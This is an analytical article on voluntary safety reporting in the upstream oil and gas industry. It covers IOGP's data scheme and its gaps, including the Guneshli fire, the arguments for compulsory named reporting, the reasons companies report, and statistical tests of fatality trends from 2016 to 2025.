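IOGP expects that workers will sometimes be unable to follow a fundamental. It wants them to say so, because the equipment may need to change, and it strongly advises companies not to punish anyone for not following one. For the Life-Saving Rules, it leaves discipline to each company but urges companies to look first for the reasons a rule was broken.

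IOGP has since extended the analysis to 2023. It could link 64 of the 68 fatal events with enough detail (94%) to at least one fundamental, but principles as broad as "apply procedures" and "recognise change" would fit most industrial accidents. It could link a smaller share of the deaths, 105 of the 158 in all 81 events, or about two-thirds. Not all ten fundamentals came from the data. IOGP added the ones on respecting hazards and weak signals later, because it judged that these issues lay behind many of the incidents.

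### How many companies use them

Steve Norton, Frost's predecessor, told HSE Review that these were IOGP's two "most adopted" recommended practices. He didn't say how many companies had adopted them, and IOGP does not require its members to use the fundamentals. The rules were also IOGP's most downloaded guidance, with more than 5,600 downloads in a year, but downloads don't show whether anyone changed how they worked.

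Shell is a better example. It had used its own 12 life-saving rules since 2009 and replaced them with IOGP's nine, with a launch planned for 2021. It liked the line of fire rule and the first-person wording, and major suppliers wanted a common standard, according to JPT's *Transition to Industry Life-Saving Rules Embeds Human Performance in Practice*. Giving up a programme it believed had saved many lives must have taken Shell some effort, so its decision is stronger evidence of support than an endorsement. BP's upstream business was also introducing the rules by 2020.

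Other industry bodies have backed IOGP's Life-Saving Rules. IMCA's *The IOGP Life-Saving Rules* (2020) recommends them to marine contractors as a common standard that works across languages and cultures. JIG's *Life-Saving Rules* (2021), a bulletin for companies that handle aviation fuel, repeats the figure of 376 lives and credits IOGP, so it is not independent confirmation. In Canada, many companies replaced their own versions with ten rules from the industry body Energy Safety Canada, according to OHS Canada. Those ten are aligned with IOGP's nine, but a contractor who works in both Canada and the North Sea may still have to learn two sets.

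The fundamentals have less evidence behind them. A senior official at Australia's offshore regulator said he believed that adopting them would reduce process safety incidents. Step Change in Safety, a British offshore safety group, built training material around them, and IMCA's *Process Safety Fundamentals* (2022) shared that material with marine contractors. ConocoPhillips' *Process safety* calls "the Process Safety Fundamentals" foundational to the company's work but doesn't specify whether these are IOGP's.

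## The case for compulsory reporting with companies named

A shared database can show how dangerous an industry is only if the most dangerous companies are in it. Elmer "Bud" Danenberger, a retired US offshore regulator, writes on his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, that "voluntary reporting is seldom complete reporting" because some companies care more about confidentiality than about completeness.

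Danenberger worked for 38 years as an engineer in the US Department of the Interior's offshore oil and gas programme, according to *About Bud* on Bud's Offshore Energy. When he retired in January 2010, three months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, he was chief of offshore regulatory programs at the Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator. The introduction to his University of Houston oral history interview confirms that he held this post. He has since consulted for oil companies, government agencies, an environmental organisation and the national commission on the disaster. He favours regulation, as one might expect of a former regulator, but anyone can check most of his figures against public records.

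He wants the data held by an independent body with no ties to an industry lobby group, and companies' fees to pay only for the reporting system. He would require every operating company, by contract or by regulation, to report in full. The body would audit what companies submit, and its reports would name those responsible for serious incidents. IOGP's scheme is nearly the opposite, since IOGP lobbies for the industry, lets members decide whether to report, and replaces their names with codes.

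### Three deaths out of twelve

Danenberger's main evidence comes from another voluntary scheme, run by the US Center for Offshore Safety (COS). COS grew out of the Deepwater Horizon commission's call for an industry-funded safety body like the one for American nuclear power plants. Danenberger compared the deaths in COS's annual reports on its members' incidents with the records of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the current federal offshore regulator. He chose deaths because they matter most and are the easiest incidents to verify.

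| Year | Deaths in COS's reports | Occupational deaths in federal waters | Deaths that COS missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 | Two, unexplained |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | One at Fieldwood, a non-member |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 | Five at non-members' facilities |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | One during work for a member |
| Total | 3 | 12 | Nine |

COS therefore recorded a quarter of the deaths. Six of the nine it missed occurred at non-member companies. That number could be as high as eight, because Danenberger does not say where the two missing deaths of 2020 occurred. COS never promised to cover non-members, so most of the gap is due to incomplete membership rather than concealment by members.

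COS's record for its own members is better but still poor. Members had between four and six of the deaths, depending on whether the two unexplained ones are included, and COS recorded three, so it missed at least one that a member should have reported. Danenberger does not explain why, and it could have been a mistake or a dispute over definitions.

The comparison also depends on his count of 12. BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* gives eight occupational deaths for the same years, because the official figure for 2022 leaves out four people who died in a helicopter crash. By the official count, COS recorded three deaths out of eight.

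COS's coverage looks much more complete when measured by hours worked. Its members accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024, a figure that Danenberger checked against BSEE's data and accepts. In 2020 their share was about two-thirds, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). So non-members worked roughly a fifth to a third of the hours but had at least half the deaths. One helicopter crash caused four of those deaths, and without it the difference would be much smaller.

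There are other reasons to think the companies that don't report are more dangerous than those that do. The non-members include Cox, which had by far the most safety violations in 2024, and Fieldwood, which Danenberger calls "troubled". Only two drilling contractors belong to COS, and no production contractors do, although production contractors do most of the platform work in shallow water. Many shallow-water operators are not members either. The National Academies report that federal safety audits found an average of 11 deficiencies at companies working in shallow water and five at those in deep water. The shallow-water platforms are also old, averaging more than 37 years at the start of 2022.

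If IOGP's missing companies are similar, its published rates make the industry look safer than it is, even if every figure in its database is correct.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, reviewed all the public data on offshore safety since Deepwater Horizon. They found important improvements, but also that companies' reporting and sharing were still incomplete. They concluded that the data could not yet support an estimate of the industry's risk of a major accident, so any estimate would have to rely on expert judgement.

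The same chapter contains good evidence that compulsory reporting fills gaps. The work hours that companies reported to the regulator were apparently inconsistent or incomplete before 2010, the first year of mandatory reporting according to BSEE's *Aggregated Data of OCS Oil and Gas Industry Activities* (2025). The data covered nearly all companies in federal waters from 2011, and at least 99% from 2014. COS, by comparison, covered about 60% of the hours in 2019. Companies might have reported more after Deepwater Horizon even without a mandate, but COS also started after the disaster and never came close to 99%.

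The National Academies also describe SafeOCS, a government scheme that doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. BSEE pays for it, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it, because a federal statistical agency can protect the reports from lawsuits and freedom of information requests. By May 2022, 22 companies had joined the voluntary part of the scheme, agreeing to share their complete incident databases, including near misses. The operators among them produced about 92% of the Gulf's federal offshore oil and gas in 2020 and 87% in 2021. That coverage is high, but it is measured by production, so small companies with old platforms could still be missing. The scheme also had no exposure measure yet, so it could not calculate incident rates.

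The other two parts are compulsory. In one, operators must report failures of blowout preventers and related equipment within 30 days and investigate the cause within 120 days. SafeOCS received 4,633 of these reports between 2017 and 2021. Crews found more than 85% of the failures while the equipment was not in operation, mostly during routine maintenance, inspection or testing, and only one failure in the five years leaked fluid from a well. Supporters of voluntary reporting doubt that a regulator can collect reports of such minor events. The figures don't show how many failures went unreported, but they show that a legal duty can produce many reports of minor problems.

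The second compulsory part covers the safety valves that shut off production in an emergency. Using other sources, such as the violations that inspectors had written up, the statistics bureau estimated that companies did not report almost 35% of valve failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020, even though reporting was both compulsory and confidential. A legal duty is evidently not enough without inspections, and a promise of confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will report.

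### Two disasters and IOGP's tables

Checking IOGP's data the way Danenberger checked COS's would require a reliable count of upstream deaths in about 90 countries. A simpler test is to look for specific disasters that should appear in IOGP's tables.

Under IOGP's rules, the 11 deaths on Deepwater Horizon belong in the 2010 submission of BP, which operated the well, even though most of the crew worked for contractors. It is unclear whether IOGP's tables include them. IOGP's catalogue entry for the 2010 report lists the report's indicators but no individual accidents. The official US table shows 12 deaths for 2010, and the National Academies confirm that these include the 11.

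The second is a fire in Azerbaijan. On 4 December 2015 a storm on the Caspian Sea tore a gas line at Platform 10 in the state oil company SOCAR's Guneshli field. Rescuers saved 33 of the 63 crew. A week later officials had confirmed seven deaths, and 23 people were still missing (IWPR, *Safety Questions After Azerbaijan Oil Rig Blaze*). By February the count was 12 dead and 18 missing (The Energy Year, *Rig fire at Socar-owned platform extinguished*, 2016). A separate evaluation, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report on accident at Guneshli oil field platform* (2016), gave 19 missing and alleged serious violations of safety rules.

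IOGP's *Safety in numbers* (2016), its summary of the 2015 data, reports 54 deaths worldwide and doesn't mention Guneshli. The detailed figures show that the fire cannot be in the data in full. IOGP recorded 21 offshore deaths in 2015, an offshore fatal accident rate of 2.21 and an offshore fatal incident rate of 1.47. Both rates use the same hours, so the number of offshore fatal incidents was:

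21 × (1.47 ÷ 2.21) ≈ 14

Each of those incidents killed at least one person. If 13 of them killed exactly one, the last could have killed at most:

21 − 13 = 8

An accident with 12 confirmed deaths does not fit, though an entry that counted only some of them would, since officials had confirmed only seven by 11 December. But the count had reached 12 by February, when companies would have been preparing their submissions, and IOGP's rules count a death in the year of the accident.

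The most likely explanation is that SOCAR sent no data for 2015, though this has not been confirmed. If so, the worst offshore accident of the year is missing because its operator had no duty to report.

Adding the 12 confirmed deaths would raise IOGP's fatal accident rate for 2015 from 1.45 to about 1.77. Adding the 18 missing people as well would raise it to about 2.26, more than 50% above IOGP's figure. Both rates would be somewhat lower if the hours worked at SOCAR were also included.

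IOGP does not systematically leave out large accidents at contributing companies. Its 2016 data include 19 deaths in two helicopter crashes, more than a third of that year's total.

### Gaps in the official counts

In its report on process safety events in 2025, IOGP warns that the voluntary submissions "are not necessarily representative of the entire upstream oil and gas industry". But the catalogue entry for the 2010 report has no such warning and still describes its figures as the safety performance of the global industry.

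The caveat is a reasonable defence of the database as a source of lessons. An engineer can learn from an account of a dropped load even if another company has hidden a similar accident. Danenberger credits COS with improving companies' safety management and spreading lessons, but he objects to using its figures to judge the industry's performance. The caveat doesn't answer that objection, because IOGP also publishes its own figures as benchmarks and trends.

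A better reply is that official counts also have gaps. On 29 December 2022 a helicopter crashed on the landing deck of an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, killing four people. BSEE's table for 2022 shows one death, from another accident. Bud's Offshore Energy pointed out the error in March 2024, when BSEE first published the figures, but BSEE had still not corrected the table when it added figures for 2025. Policy doesn't easily explain the omission, because BSEE's count for 2019 includes two deaths from a helicopter crash that another agency was responsible for investigating.

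Other deaths are missing because they fall outside BSEE's reporting criteria. These made up nearly half the known deaths of offshore workers in the Gulf between 2005 and 2019, according to an investigation by Drilled News and the news site Southerly. BSEE leaves out deaths in state waters, which are closer to shore, and deaths on the way to a platform. When a lift boat capsized in April 2021 on its way to an oil and gas lease, six men died and seven went missing. BSEE included none of them in its total of two deaths for the year.

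BSEE also leaves out deaths that it judges unrelated to work, which made up 24 of the 83 known deaths. One was a man who collapsed on a platform in November 2018 and died of a heart attack. Excluding a heart attack may be fair, but an employer that sends someone to work on a platform 30 miles offshore also puts him far from a hospital.

International regulators' figures are no better. Bud's Offshore Energy complained that by the middle of 2023 the International Regulators' Forum, which had urged companies to share more data, had published nothing later than 2020. The forum's guidelines leave out helicopter operations, seismic surveys, subsea wells, illnesses and deaths from natural causes. IOGP's data include deaths in helicopter crashes and seismic work, and are published more quickly. BSEE took 14 months to publish its 2022 figures, while IOGP's latest report came out less than six months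 after the year it covers.

These failures weaken the case for relying on a regulator's figures alone, but deaths left out of those figures are easier to trace than incidents missing from a voluntary scheme. US law requires companies to report every death in federal waters, so the regulator usually knows about a death before it decides not to count it. Journalists could find many of the excluded deaths by requesting BSEE's records under the Freedom of Information Act, whereas IOGP has no report to release if a company never sent one. Danenberger, who has complained about the official figures for years, still thinks regulators should lead the collection of incident data.

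### Audits, independence and names

Auditing looks like the easiest of Danenberger's proposals to adopt. IOGP's existing checks cover only what companies enter, whereas an auditor could compare a company's submission with its internal records or with outside sources, as the statistics bureau did for safety valves. IOGP could start by checking each year's list of deaths against regulators' tables and news reports. If an accident were missing, the secretariat could ask the company about it without naming the company to anyone else.

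The argument for an independent holder rests more on principle. An association that lobbies for an industry has a reason to prefer flattering figures, but Danenberger doesn't show that lobbying influenced COS's counts, and the Guneshli gap can be explained without it. SafeOCS does show that an independent body can hold the data without publishing companies' names. But its legal protection may not last, because a government can change the terms, as a company's lawyers would probably notice. In 2022 BSEE proposed removing operators' option to report blowout preventer failures through SafeOCS and making them report directly to BSEE, so that it would receive the reports sooner.

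Naming companies is the most contentious proposal, although regulators already do it in some official data. BSEE's incident spreadsheets list the operator and the facility, as the National Academies note, and its inspection records are also public. Danenberger could see from them that a few companies, especially those that had taken over Cox's operations, had a disproportionate share of the violations in 2025, while the six largest oil producers had excellent records. IOGP's coded results can show that one company is far worse than the rest, but a contractor deciding whether to work for a particular company cannot tell whether it is that one.

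Danenberger would name companies for both of COS's main classes of incident, but the case is stronger for the first. That class covers deaths, losses of well control, large spills and other serious events, and COS's members reported ten of these in 2021. Naming a company for a death would do little to discourage candid reporting, because the press has often named the company already. The second class includes any recordable injury, even a cut that needs stitches. Naming companies for every cut would give managers a reason to call the treatment first aid, which isn't recordable.

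Compulsory reporting is the hardest proposal to apply worldwide. The US could compel offshore operators because one government controlled the waters. Before 2010, operators there could choose whether to follow the industry's safety management standard, and some did not, so the government made it a legal requirement after Deepwater Horizon. IOGP could make reporting a condition of membership, which would have applied to the seven of its 50 operating members that sent nothing for 2016, but it could not compel companies that left or never joined. The state owned the operator at Guneshli, so the Azerbaijani government would have had to compel its own company to report.

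## Why companies report without a legal duty

IOGP cannot make any company submit its safety figures, but 56 companies reported for 2025, up from 22 for 1985, the scheme's first year.

### How many companies report

Between 49 and 52 companies reported each year from 2012 to 2015, with 49 in both 2012 (ISHN, *Oil, gas industry fatalities down globally*, 2013) and 2015 (IOGP). The number fell to 43 for 2016 (ISHN, *Oil industry fatality data shows need for "Life-Saving Rules"*, 2017), then rose slowly to 45 for 2017 (HSE Now, *Safety Performance in 2017*, 2018) and 46 for 2018 (HSE Now, *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents*). For 2020, 48 of IOGP's 58 operating members reported (JPT, *IOGP Annual Safety Report Sees Accident Numbers Dive*).

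| Year of data | Companies reporting | Operating members | Hours worked (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 49 | – | 3,691 |
| 2015 | 49 | – | 3,719 |
| 2016 | 43 | 50 | 2,896 |
| 2017 | 45 | – | 2,999 |
| 2018 | 46 | – | 3,066 |
| 2020 | 48 | 58 | 2,544 |
| 2023 | 58 | 71 | 3,291 |
| 2024 | 56 | – | 4,159 |
| 2025 | 56 | – | 3,852 |

IOGP has published the count of 58 companies and the total of 3.3 billion hours. The total of 71 operating members and the counts for 2024 and 2025 are less certain, because they come from a draft report that IOGP dated May 2026 and put on a test website. Some tables in the draft are headed with the wrong years, though its totals for 2024 match those that JPT published.

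If the figure of 71 is right, the share of operating members that report fell only slightly, from 86% for 2016 to 83% for 2020 and 82% for 2023. Over the same period, the number that sent no data rose from seven to 13.

The number of contributing companies can also fall without any loss of data. Between 2000 and 2002, when Chevron merged with Texaco and Conoco with Phillips, it fell from 44 to 35, but the hours reported rose by 30%. By contrast, nine fewer companies reported for 2016 than for 2014, and the hours reported fell by a third. The oil price had collapsed in between, so some companies probably cut back on work, on reporting or on IOGP membership.

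### Who stays out

IOGP does not publish a list of members that submit no data. Saudi Aramco, which was missing for 2018 to 2020, is also missing from the draft list of contributors for 2023. The 2023 database records 139,000 hours of work in all of Saudi Arabia, equivalent to about 70 full-time workers, compared with 198 million hours in neighbouring Kuwait.

Sanctions explain some other gaps. IOGP excluded Russia and Iran, and the sanctioned companies there, from the data for 2022 and 2023, whether or not those companies would have reported.

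Other companies report only part of their work. Capricorn Energy, Kazakhstan's KMG, India's ONGC and Azerbaijan's SOCAR sent no contractor data for 2023. Contractors worked 73% of the hours in the database that year, so the three big state companies may have left out most of the work at their sites. SOCAR apparently sent nothing for the year of the Guneshli fire. It reported 83 million hours for 2023, but if another fire killed contractors, their deaths would presumably still be missing from the database.

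### The free-rider problem

Anyone who gives a name and an email address can download IOGP's annual report for free. A company could therefore read what 56 others had sent without contributing anything, which economists call free riding.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that if everyone gets a benefit whether or not they help pay for it, each has a reason to leave the cost to the others, even when all of them want the benefit. He expected large groups to fail to provide such benefits unless someone forced members to contribute or gave contributors something extra (a "selective incentive"). Small groups do better, because one member may gain enough to make paying the whole cost worthwhile.

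A company deciding purely on its own interest would report if:

v + s > c

Here v is how much a company's own data add to the value it gets from the report, s is any extra benefit that only contributors receive, and c is the cost of reporting. IOGP's scheme is hard to explain because v is close to zero. Pooled data can show trends that even the largest companies cannot see in their own data, as JPT points out, but a company already knows about its own accidents and can add them to the published totals itself. Unless it cares about other companies' safety, it gains from reporting only if s is larger than c.

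Olson's point about large members fits some of the data. Ten companies supplied 62% of the work hours reported for 2023, and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, supplied 12% alone. But 12 of the 58 contributors reported fewer than 5 million hours each. Capricorn reported 377,000, the work of about 190 people. The results would barely change if a company that small dropped out, so on Olson's theory it should be among the first to free-ride. Since such companies still report, either reporting takes very little time and money, or contributors get something from it that non-contributors don't.

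The documented reasons for the scheme come almost entirely from IOGP, which lists trend analysis, benchmarking and finding the areas where more effort would help most. In JPT, Olav Skår, then IOGP's safety director, called the data "critical for us to help define focus areas for improvement". *From global upstream safety data to action* (2020), a paper with an IOGP author, describes how the association's work groups use the data. These sources explain why IOGP wants the figures, but not why a particular company sends them. Outsiders have to infer that from how the scheme works and what companies choose to submit.

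### Comparison with other companies

The most obvious reason a company might report is to compare its safety record with those of other companies. IOGP ranks contributors by lost time injury rate and gives them new codes each year, so readers cannot follow one company over time. It publishes a fatal accident rate only for companies with more than 50 million work hours, and 19 companies passed that threshold for 2023. Smaller companies can still compare injury rates, overall and for particular kinds of work.

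Injury rates differ widely between companies. In the draft's company table, which appears to contain 2025 data, company D had 5.42 recordable injuries per million hours of drilling and company OO had 0.27. A safety manager at company D could use that gap to ask for more money or staff. The comparison can also show a company where to look for problems, such as among its own employees rather than its contractors. For 2023, contractors had the lower recordable injury rate at 13 of the 54 companies that reported both.

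But a company can make these comparisons without contributing. The definitions and coded results are public, so it could work out its own rate and see where it would rank. IOGP's staff do check contributors' figures, which makes the comparison more reliable, but this selective incentive is probably small. Benchmarking is therefore a good reason for companies to want the report to exist, but a weaker reason to send their own data.

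It also gives them a reason to undercount. From 2021 to 2025, contributors in the Middle East had 0.78 deaths per 100 million hours worked and those in Europe had 0.34, according to a calculation from the draft tables. Yet the Middle East's recordable injury rate for 2025 was 0.37 per million hours, a sixth of Europe's 2.21. Europe's death rate is based on only four deaths and could easily have been higher. Even so, it is hard to believe that workers in Europe are injured six times as often. Companies there probably record many more of their minor injuries.

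Some companies report accidents that make them look terrible, so concern for appearances cannot be the only motive. According to ISHN, one company's figures for 2012 included a gas pipeline explosion that killed 31 people, more than a third of the year's 88 deaths. The company could have withheld its data for that year without breaking any IOGP rule.

### Figures that companies already collect

Reporting to IOGP takes less work if a company has already counted the same injuries for someone else. In US federal waters, operators must report every death to BSEE. Since July 2006 they have also had to report any injury that requires medical evacuation or leads to at least a day of missed work, restricted work or job transfer. BSEE separately requires all operators to submit performance data.

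In Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) apply offshore as well as on land. Their thresholds for reporting injuries are higher than IOGP's.

| Incident | IOGP asks for it | US federal waters | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related death | Yes | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Injury with at least one day off work | Yes | Compulsory | Compulsory if the worker cannot do normal work for more than seven days, or if the injury is on a list of serious ones |
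| Injury with restricted work only | Yes | Compulsory | As above |
| Injury with medical treatment only | Yes | Compulsory if the worker is evacuated for treatment | Compulsory if the injury is on the list |
| Event that hurt nobody | A few, chosen by the company | Compulsory for certain types | Compulsory for listed "dangerous occurrences" |

The US duty to report harmless events produces many reports. BSEE counted 401 lifting incidents in 2025 but only 192 injuries of all kinds, so at least half of the lifting incidents probably injured nobody. An American offshore operator already has most of the data IOGP asks for, and may need to do little more than total it under slightly different definitions.

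Companies have similar duties elsewhere. In Australia, they report hours worked, incidents and injuries to the offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, according to its *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*. Norway's Havtil, formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority, recorded 208 reportable offshore injuries in 2025 and classed 23 of them as serious.

However, these four countries accounted for only 15% of the hours in IOGP's database for 2023, and BSEE's rules don't cover American work on land. Other countries have reporting laws too, but finding out how closely they match IOGP's forms would take a survey of some 90 legal systems. Companies' internal records probably matter more than these laws. An international company is likely to use a similar recording system everywhere, and many contracts require contractors to report accidents to the oil company. Investors and clients may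 also ask for injury rates.

The gaps in the submissions are better evidence that the effort of reporting affects what companies share. BP, Cenovus, ConocoPhillips, Equinor and Hess reported their injuries for 2023 but not how many days of work the injured people lost. Several of these are among the world's largest oil companies and could surely have counted the days. They seem to send the figures they already have and leave the rest blank. Overall, contributors gave the number of days for 81% of lost work day cases.

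Companies are also less willing to report on health than on safety. Only 35 gave health data for 2024, according to JPT's *IOGP, Ipieca Release 2024 Health Performance Report*, even though members of a second association, Ipieca, could also take part. Safety data came from 56 companies. The health report uses scores for how well developed a company's health programmes are, which someone has to assess, whereas companies usually have an injury count already.

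### What the figures give away

Injury counts contain few commercial secrets. A competitor can't learn from them where a company has found oil or what it pays for a rig. Workforce size is hardly secret either, since IOGP publishes the hours each named contributor reported, to the nearest thousand.

The rule for publishing results by country is surprisingly relaxed. To protect anonymity, IOGP gives a country's injury rate only if at least two companies reported there and they worked at least 50,000 hours between them. With exactly two companies, though, each can work out the other's result:

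rival's injuries = (country's rate × country's hours) − own injuries

Two companies reported data for Congo in 2023, covering 34 million work hours. If the lost time injury rate there was 0.3 per million hours, the two had about ten injuries between them, and a company that had four would know the other had six. If companies worried much about rivals seeing their injury counts, they would presumably have insisted on at least three reporting companies per country.

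Companies are more careful with descriptions of what went wrong than with injury statistics, as the legal objections to sharing lessons through Toolbox showed. IOGP also asks each company for only a small number of high potential events. This helps explain why the injury statistics are much more complete than the accounts of near misses. Having little to hide removes an objection to reporting, but a company also needs a reason to report.

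### The fear of someone else's disaster

One possible reason companies report voluntarily is that an accident at one can harm the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one US chemical company also hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry set up Responsible Care, its own safety and environmental programme. They describe an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any one company can damage. Governments can also respond to one company's accident by tightening the rules for every company.

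Skår had a similar worry, and told JPT that the industry was "only one major process safety or helicopter incident away from reversing the improving trend".

If this fear led companies to report, more should have done so after a major disaster. The number of contributors rose after Deepwater Horizon, from 42 for 2010 to 52 for 2014, but oil prices were high for most of those years, so companies could also afford to do more. After the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 men on a North Sea platform in July 1988, the number fell from 35 for that year to 33 and then 31. The scheme began before both disasters.

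The explanation is also flawed, because a better reputation for the industry helps companies that send nothing as much as those that report. This recreates the free-rider problem in another form, so something has to put pressure on individual companies to report.

American nuclear operators solved this by setting up a much stricter organisation than IOGP, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute, described in Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), inspects and rates their plants and shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives. The chief executive responsible for a badly run plant therefore has to face peers who know about it and whose own businesses could suffer from an accident there. If a company ignores the institute, the federal regulator can intervene.

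IOGP's codes prevent this kind of pressure. Other members don't know which company is company D, so they can't call its chief executive to ask what is being done about the drilling injuries. They can easily criticize a company by name only for being absent from the list of contributors.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members accept costs that the law doesn't impose, and in return get a good reputation that outsiders can recognise and non-members cannot share. Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. To get the certificate, a company must let an outside auditor check its systems.

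IOGP's data scheme is a weak club by this standard. IOGP names contributors in its report but gives them no certificate, and no outside auditor checks their figures. A member that sends no data can still call itself an IOGP member and use the members-only data.

### Pressure from regulators and partners

The International Regulators' Forum tried to put some pressure on companies in June 2018 by appealing for more data sharing, but participation in IOGP's scheme barely grew. The number of contributors rose from 45 for 2017 to 46 for 2018 and 48 for both 2019 and 2020. Because IOGP had gained operating members in the meantime, the proportion of them that reported was slightly lower for 2020 than for 2016. The forum had asked for wider sharing in general, so companies could have responded in other ways.

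The big increase came in the 2023 data, when seven more companies reported than the year before. About 70% of the extra work hours were in the Middle East, where the reported total rose from 507 million to 1,009 million. Five state-controlled companies from the Gulf (ADNOC, Kuwait Oil Company, QatarEnergy, QatarEnergy LNG and Bahrain's Bapco Energies) supplied a quarter of all hours in the database that year. None of their governments belongs to the regulators' forum. Pressure from private shareholders is also unlikely to explain why state-controlled companies report.

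The Gulf state companies' foreign partners may have had more influence. Fourteen companies reported hours in the United Arab Emirates for 2023 and eight in Qatar, and international oil companies own shares in many of the fields that the state companies run. A partner that uses IOGP's definitions at home would want the operator to use them too. The state companies may also want to show foreign partners and contractors that they meet international standards. Both explanations are guesses, which IOGP could test by adding a question about motives to the self-assessment form that every contributor fills in.

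## Whether shared incident data has made the work safer

Upstream work kills far fewer people per hour than it did when IOGP began collecting data. The fatal accident rate (FAR) fell by more than 90% between 1985 and 2024, according to *Monthly Reflections June 2025* (Norton, 2025), which said the figures gave "a sense of optimism that we are on the right path". A year later, IOGP reported 52 deaths for 2025, the most since 2015.

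### The fall in deaths

The death rate fell by more than 90% between 1985 and 2024, to 0.77 per 100 million hours, so the 1985 rate was at least 7.7. *Oil & Gas industry safety improves over past ten years* (2013) reports a 2012 rate of 2.38, 52% lower than in 2003, which puts the 2003 rate at about 5.0. The 2012 rate was 27% higher than in 2011, mainly because of the pipeline explosion that killed 31 people. Without those deaths it would have been 1.54, lower than in 2011.

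Most of the figures since 2016 come from IOGP's draft report on the 2025 data. Some fatal incident counts come from HSE Now, JPT and JPT's *IOGP Releases 2021 Safety Data*, and the 2018 count is calculated from the fatal incident rate (FIR).

| Year | Deaths | Fatal incidents | Hours (millions) | FAR | FIR | TRIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 29 | 2,896 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 2017 | 33 | 30 | 2,999 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
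| 2018 | 31 | 27 | 3,066 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2019 | 25 | 22 | 3,038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 14 | 12 | 2,544 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 2021 | 20 | 15 | 2,679 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 2022 | 33 | 29 | 2,579 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 27 | 17 | 3,291 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 2024 | 32 | 21 | 4,159 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2025 | 52 | 40 | 3,852 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came before this decade. The fatal accident rate (FAR) fell from an average of 1.05 in 2016–2020 to 0.99 in 2021–2025, and the fatal incident rate (FIR) fell a little more, from 0.83 to 0.74. Even if the work had stayed just as dangerous, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten.

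News reports have often made too much of one year's change. HSE Now's headline on the 2017 data was "Fewer Fatalities Than Ever". The fatal accident rate had fallen by 36%, but the number of fatal incidents had risen from 29 to 30. The rate fell because two helicopter crashes had killed 19 people in 2016. JPT's *IOGP Reports Fewer Fatalities and Injuries in 2019* calls that year's 19% fall in the rate "statistically valid". But fatal incidents had gone from 27 to 22, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 30% of the time.

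### Whether bad luck explains 2025

In 2025 the FAR rose by 75% while the total recordable injury rate (TRIR) fell by 6%, according to Frost. No single disaster caused the rise, as 35 of the 40 fatal incidents killed one person each and the other five killed 17 people in total. Asia and Australasia accounted for most of the increase, with 15 fatal incidents, up from two in 2024. Onshore deaths rose from 17 to 39, while offshore deaths fell from 15 to 13.

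To test whether this was bad luck, it is better to count incidents than deaths, because one explosion can kill several people at once. There were 61 fatal incidents in 2024 and 2025 together. If an hour's work was equally dangerous in both years, the incidents should divide roughly in proportion to the hours, and the number to expect in 2025 is:

61 × 3,852 ÷ (4,159 + 3,852) = 29.3

The actual number was 40. Under the binomial distribution, which describes repeated tosses of a weighted coin, the chance of 40 or more is about 0.4%. On this test, luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two years.

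But nobody would have bothered with the test if 2025 had been an ordinary year. There are nine year-to-year changes in the table, and anyone who searches them for the worst has nine chances to find something alarming. The chance that at least one of nine would look as unlikely as this is roughly:

1 − (1 − 0.0044)⁹ = 4%

The comparison also starts from a low base, since 2024 had the second-lowest fatal incident rate of the decade. If all ten years had carried the same underlying risk, we would expect about 30 fatal incidents in 2025, with about a 4% chance of 40 or more. At least one year that bad would occur by chance in about three out of ten such decades.

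A fairer test uses the whole decade without singling out any year. Each year contributes the squared difference between the actual number of fatal incidents and the number expected from the hours worked, divided by the expected number. The ten results add up to 23.2. If the differences were due to chance alone, a total at least that high would occur about 0.6% of the time (a chi-squared test with nine degrees of freedom).

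So something other than luck probably changed from year to year. It could have been safety, or it could have been which companies reported and how completely. The unusually low counts for 2020, 2023 and 2024 contribute more to the total than the high ones for 2022 and 2025. The FIR for 2025 was also close to those for 2016 and 2017, so part of what needs explaining is why the figures for 2023 and 2024 were so low.

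The figures for 2026 may be bad too. Frost wrote in June that three accidents in the previous five weeks, involving lifeboat maintenance, process safety and a helicopter, had killed 30 people in the oil and gas industry. If all three happened at companies that report to IOGP, those five weeks had nearly as many deaths as the whole of 2024.

### Why the long decline is weak evidence for sharing

Crediting shared data with the fall in deaths since 1985 would require an estimate of how many people would have died without it. Researchers would usually compare companies that had the data with similar companies that did not, but IOGP's report is free to everyone, so there is no obvious group that lacked the data.

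Other changes over the same period could each have reduced deaths even if IOGP had published no data. Machines took over much of the pipe handling on drilling floors, which used to put workers' hands and heads close to heavy moving steel. After Piper Alpha, Britain made operators set out in a formal safety case how they would control the major hazards on each installation. The US made safety management systems compulsory offshore after Deepwater Horizon.

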